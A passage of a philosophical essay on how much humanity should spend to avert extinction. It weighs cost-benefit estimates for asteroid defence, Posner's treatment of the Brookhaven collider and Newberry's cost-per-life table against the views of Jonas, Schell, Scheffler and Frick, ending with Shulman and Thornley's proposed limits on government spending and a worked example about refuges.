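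Posner put the cost of a strike by a ten-kilometre-wide asteroid, which could kill everyone, at $600 trillion. He valued six billion lives at $50,000 each and doubled the total to account for future lives. The world was spending about $4 million a year on the asteroid danger, which would make sense if such an asteroid struck once in 150 million years. One actually strikes once in 50 to 100 million years, so the spending looked roughly right. He assumed a two-kilometre asteroid would kill 1.5 billion people, valued each life at $2 million, and added nothing for future lives. The same spending would make sense if the yearly chance of that strike were about 1 in 750 million, but the real chance is about 1 in 250,000. His case for spending more therefore rested on the smaller asteroid, which most people would survive.

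This odd result arises because Posner values lives at a hundredth of the usual figure when the yearly risk is below one in a million. Parson finds none of Posner's reasons persuasive. At $2 million each, the deaths of six billion living people would cost $12 quadrillion. Spending $4 million a year would then be far too little for the larger asteroid as well, even without counting future lives.

Parson agrees that the world should do more about these risks, but he thinks Posner's method gives little help in deciding what to do. If no measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is nothing, however terrible the disaster would be. The estimates can also be too uncertain to settle a question. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York in 2000, some people feared it might create a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. Posner estimated the collider's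 net benefit at $400 million and the expected harm from this danger at $500 million, which implies that it should not run. But if the yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 500 million, the upper limit that one group of physicists calculated, the expected harm would be only $10 million, which implies that it should.

Parson thinks people would really base such a decision on the kind of society they want, and on whether they see the endless pursuit of knowledge, and perhaps the settlement of other planets, as noble or reckless. So even cost-benefit analysis doesn't always keep ideals about the future out of the discussion. It does so best with asteroids, where safety requires giving up little besides money.

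RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) shows how much counting future people can change the amount worth spending on prevention. It reports a calculation by the writer Bryan Walsh that values each present and future life at $50,000, which puts the cost of extinction at $150 quintillion. This would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year to prevent a cataclysmic asteroid strike, more than nine times the value of the world economy. But that figure would make sense only if asteroids had a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing extinction each year. If the chance were 1 in 100 million, the figure would be $1.5 trillion.

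The same article quotes a much smaller figure from a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny, who calculated that ordinary values for a statistical life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence, even if humanity expected to die out within a generation. Other parts of his paper do rely on distant generations. Shulman and Thornley criticise him for counting future people when he works out a project's cost per life saved, and then comparing the result with a standard that governments designed for living people.

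Matheny's figure is also out of date. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, reports that astronomers have tracked more than 95 per cent of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide. The estimated chance that an asteroid one to ten kilometres wide will hit the Earth in the next century has fallen from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 120,000. That leaves about 16,000 expected deaths over the century, or 160 a year. At $10 million each, preventing all of them would be worth $1.6 billion a year, a tenth of Matheny's lower figure.

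Newberry also estimates what the search achieved for the roughly $600 million it had cost:

| Lives that count | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| People a smaller impact would kill | $31,600 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> future people on the Earth | $18,000 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> future people in the Solar System | far less than a cent |

The last two rows assume that an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. All three assume that early warning gives people a 5 per cent chance of averting the harm, a figure Newberry calls a placeholder. Counting a million years of future people on the Earth lowers the cost per life by less than half. Whether or not we count future people, the search cost less per life than the roughly $9 million the American government will pay to save one.

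### Jonas's duty without a utopia

Many people feel that these calculations miss something. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The main difference is that other people will outlive them. Several philosophers have tried to explain why that matters without adding up the happiness of future generations.

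The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas is the clearest case of someone who rejected utopia and still thought humanity must continue. He was already arguing in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) that modern technology raises ethical questions no earlier system had to answer. His main work, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first appeared in German in 1979. With help from Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, one can set out its argument in five steps:

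1. Every living thing has purposes, if only to stay alive.
2. To have purposes is already to prefer existence to non-existence.
3. This preference is a real value in nature and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.
4. Human beings can recognise this value, and technology has given them the power to destroy it, so they are responsible for protecting it.
5. Only human beings can take on this responsibility, so their first duty is to make sure that there are always human beings.

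Jonas turned this into a rule that everyone must act only in ways whose effects are compatible with genuine human life continuing on Earth. In *Responsibility to Nature?*, Wolsing describes the rule as a new reading of Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, based on an account of what human beings are. Kant asked whether a person could consistently want everyone to follow her principle. Jonas thought this test could not rule out extinction, because a generation could perhaps agree without contradiction to be the last.

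None of the five steps requires future people to be numerous, happy or better than we are. The last chapter of Jonas's book criticizes utopianism, mainly the Marxist hope that "true" human beings will appear only after history has transformed society. Jonas replied that genuine human beings have existed all along, with all their greatness and wretchedness. Suárez Muller, in *Exploring Spiritual Eco-Humanism*, explains that Jonas separated responsibility from utopia with the horrors of the Second World War in mind, and tied it to a "heuristics of fear", the idea that people should imagine what they could lose in order to learn what they must protect. This resembles Popper's advice to remove evils one at a time, though Popper would hardly have accepted Jonas's theory of nature.

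That theory is also the most vulnerable part of the argument. The fact that living things strive to survive doesn't show that their survival is good. A tumour sustains itself too, but that is no reason for doctors to leave it alone. Jonas knew that values have no place in modern science's account of nature, and the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* describes how he proposed a new theory of nature to restore them. Readers who prefer the scientific account will reject the third step.

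Jonas's favourite example, a helpless newborn baby, is more persuasive than his theory. Any adult nearby seems to see, without further argument, that she ought to look after the baby. But the baby already exists, so the example supports a duty to leave our children a world they can live in without showing that people have a duty to make sure there will always be children.

### Schell's common world

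In *The Fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell (1982) distinguished the extinction of humanity from the deaths of the people alive at the time. He imagined that everyone became sterile and the world slowly emptied. "Not one life would have been shortened by a single day", he wrote, but the species would still die. A nuclear war would cause both losses at once, and he feared that the thought of billions of deaths would keep people from noticing the extinction.

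van Munster and Sylvest (2021), in *Nuclear weapons, extinction, and the Anthropocene*, show how much Schell owed to the philosopher Hannah Arendt. She wrote about a common world of languages, laws, buildings, works of art and memories, which people find when they are born and leave behind when they die. A person's death normally leaves this world standing, and others can remember her and continue what she began. Extinction destroys the common world, including what dead people made and hoped to pass on. For this loss to matter, later generations only have to receive what we leave them, and they can be as foolish and unhappy as we are. Schell did also count the cancellation of all future generations as a separate and even larger loss, so he cared about the distant future as well.

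Schell then drew a much stronger conclusion. He argued that because a fraction of infinity is still infinity, "we have no right to gamble" once we learn that a nuclear war might cause extinction, and we must act as though it certainly would. The political scientist Joseph Nye called this "a verbal sleight-of-hand" that produced a dubious moral equivalence. Nye was right, because if every chance of extinction is equally unacceptable, a government has no reason to prefer a risk of one in a million to a risk of one in two. It also couldn't choose between keeping and giving up its nuclear weapons if both carried some risk. But Schell's point about the common world still holds if that world is extremely valuable rather than infinitely valuable.

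### Scheffler's doomsday

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked what people would feel if they knew humanity would end soon after their own deaths. The New York Review of Books describes two of his cases, a supernova that will destroy the world in a hundred years and a sudden infertility that affects everyone. Hardly anyone now alive would die early in either case. Scheffler expects most people would still be deeply depressed, because many of their activities would lose their point. A cancer researcher may need decades to find a cure, and most of the patients it would save haven't been born. People who build institutions or add to a scholarly tradition also rely on successors. Friendship, games and physical pleasures would keep more of their value.

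In *Death and the Afterlife*, extracted in *Boston Review*, Scheffler concludes that, in one specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. People find their lives worthwhile even though they know they will die, but it would be much harder for them to do so if they knew humanity was nearing its end. Even a fairly selfish person therefore has a reason to prevent extinction, and that reason does not depend on whether 10<sup>11</sup> or 10<sup>16</sup> people will live after her.

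But humanity will end someday. If each generation's projects depend on the next generation, the last generation's projects will be pointless, which seems to make the previous generation's projects pointless too, and so on back to ours. The philosopher Mark Johnston compared this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with money from later ones and collapses when nobody new joins.

Jim Holt, in his review of Ord's book, complains that longtermism demands unlimited sacrifice, but he also has a good reply to that complaint. He uses the scene in *Annie Hall* where a boy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually end. Audiences laugh because the end is billions of years away. Our projects depend much more on the next few generations than on remote ones, so a distant end needn't trouble us. Holt thinks we should do enough to give our present values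 a hope of being realised, and leave safety after that to later generations.

But the same reply makes Scheffler's argument less useful for judging small reductions in risk. A cancer researcher who believes Ord's estimate of one in six for this century can still find her work worthwhile. She probably would not find it noticeably more worthwhile if the risk fell by one percentage point.

### Frick and the value of humanity

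In *On the survival of humanity*, the Princeton philosopher Johann Frick (2017) looks for a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on anyone's projects. He contrasts two answers to why humanity should survive. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. He develops the other, which is that humanity has final value (it is valuable for its own sake) and that trying to preserve it is the right response to this value.

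People value many other things in this way. Someone who loves tigers wants the species to survive, but she doesn't want as many tigers as possible, and she needn't think future tigers will be better than present ones. If humanity is valuable in the same way, its extinction would be a great loss even if creating happy people never makes the world better. This view suits people who find it strange to count a possible person as equal to an existing one.

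An essay called *'Humanity'* objects that it isn't clear what we should preserve. According to the essay, people usually mean more by the word than all living humans, and many definitions already contain some of the reasons for valuing humanity. If humanity is only a biological species, a few thousand people who had forgotten how to write would be enough to preserve it. If it is a civilisation capable of science and art, those people might not be enough, while posthumans might count as humanity. The essay notes that Frick leaves open what the survival of humanity means. Until someone settles this, his argument gives a clear reason to prevent everyone's death but a much less clear reason to prevent a permanent collapse.

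Another philosopher, Handfield, thinks impartial reasons of this kind may eventually favour ending the species. He argues that the main reasons to prolong it are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. If the two kinds of reason conflict, our descendants could face a tragic choice between them. That is a problem for the far future, and it doesn't weaken anyone's reasons to prevent extinction this century.

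### How far these reasons go

Cost-benefit analysis can justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on preventing catastrophes. It doesn't follow that this is the best use of the money. If Shulman and Thornley's programme saves at least five billion lives whenever it prevents a catastrophe, its cost per life, counting people everywhere, is as follows:

| | Risk falls by 0.1 points | Risk falls by 0.5 points |
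|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved worldwide | 5 million | 25 million |
| Cost per life | $80,000 | $16,000 |
| Cost compared with malaria bednets at $4,000 per life | 20 times as much | 4 times as much |

Malaria charities couldn't usefully spend $400 billion. These figures also leave out smaller disasters the programme would prevent, and its cheapest parts may be far more cost-effective than the average. But saving present lives isn't enough reason to think that reducing existential risk outweighs nearly everything else, which the astronomical value thesis would imply.

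Jonas, Schell, Scheffler and Frick each give a reason to prevent extinction that could count in addition to the value of present lives, but none of them says how to weigh that reason against other goods. Someone who thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake still has to decide how many hospitals to give up for a slightly better chance of preserving it.

Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments include in cost-benefit analysis what citizens will pay to uphold such convictions, as they sometimes do for wilderness people will never visit. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges, large shelters from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, but Shulman and Thornley want them to promise not to push governments to spend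 more than citizens are willing to pay.

Shulman and Thornley think the far-future argument "overshoots" as a guide to government policy. They argue that if the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would then vote it out. This objection is convincing against a government that cares only about existential risk. A government that gave future generations limited weight alongside its other duties could spend somewhat more than Shulman and Thornley recommend without going nearly so far.

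They add that longtermists would lose little by accepting the limit, because the best measures would already have funding and later ones would achieve less. Suppose an engineered virus has a 10 per cent chance of beginning to spread this decade and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. A detection network that halves the second chance lowers the total by 0.5 points. If safer research then halves the first chance, the total falls by only another 0.25 points. But if 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are at stake, 0.25 points amounts to 25 trillion lives in expectation, which a strong longtermist would not consider a small loss.

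A defender of the case for reducing existential risk can win allies by asking people who care nothing for the distant future to support vaccines and asteroid surveys for their present benefits. She can leave the rest of her case until governments have funded these programs. If she is wrong about the future, the money will still have saved lives. A critic can reply that most of the policies she wants can be justified without longtermism. He can support the same vaccines and ask her to defend only the extra spending whose justification depends on people who may never exist.

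The critic and the defender would disagree about whether to build a $20 billion refuge. Suppose it holds 10,000 people, and there is a 1 per cent chance this century of a disaster that kills everyone outside. The refuge would save 100 lives in expectation, worth $1 billion at $10 million each, so the critic would refuse to pay for it. The defender, who also counts the 10<sup>14</sup> people who might descend from the survivors, would think it extremely cheap. Frick or Schell could well want the refuge too, but neither has said whether $20 billion is too much.
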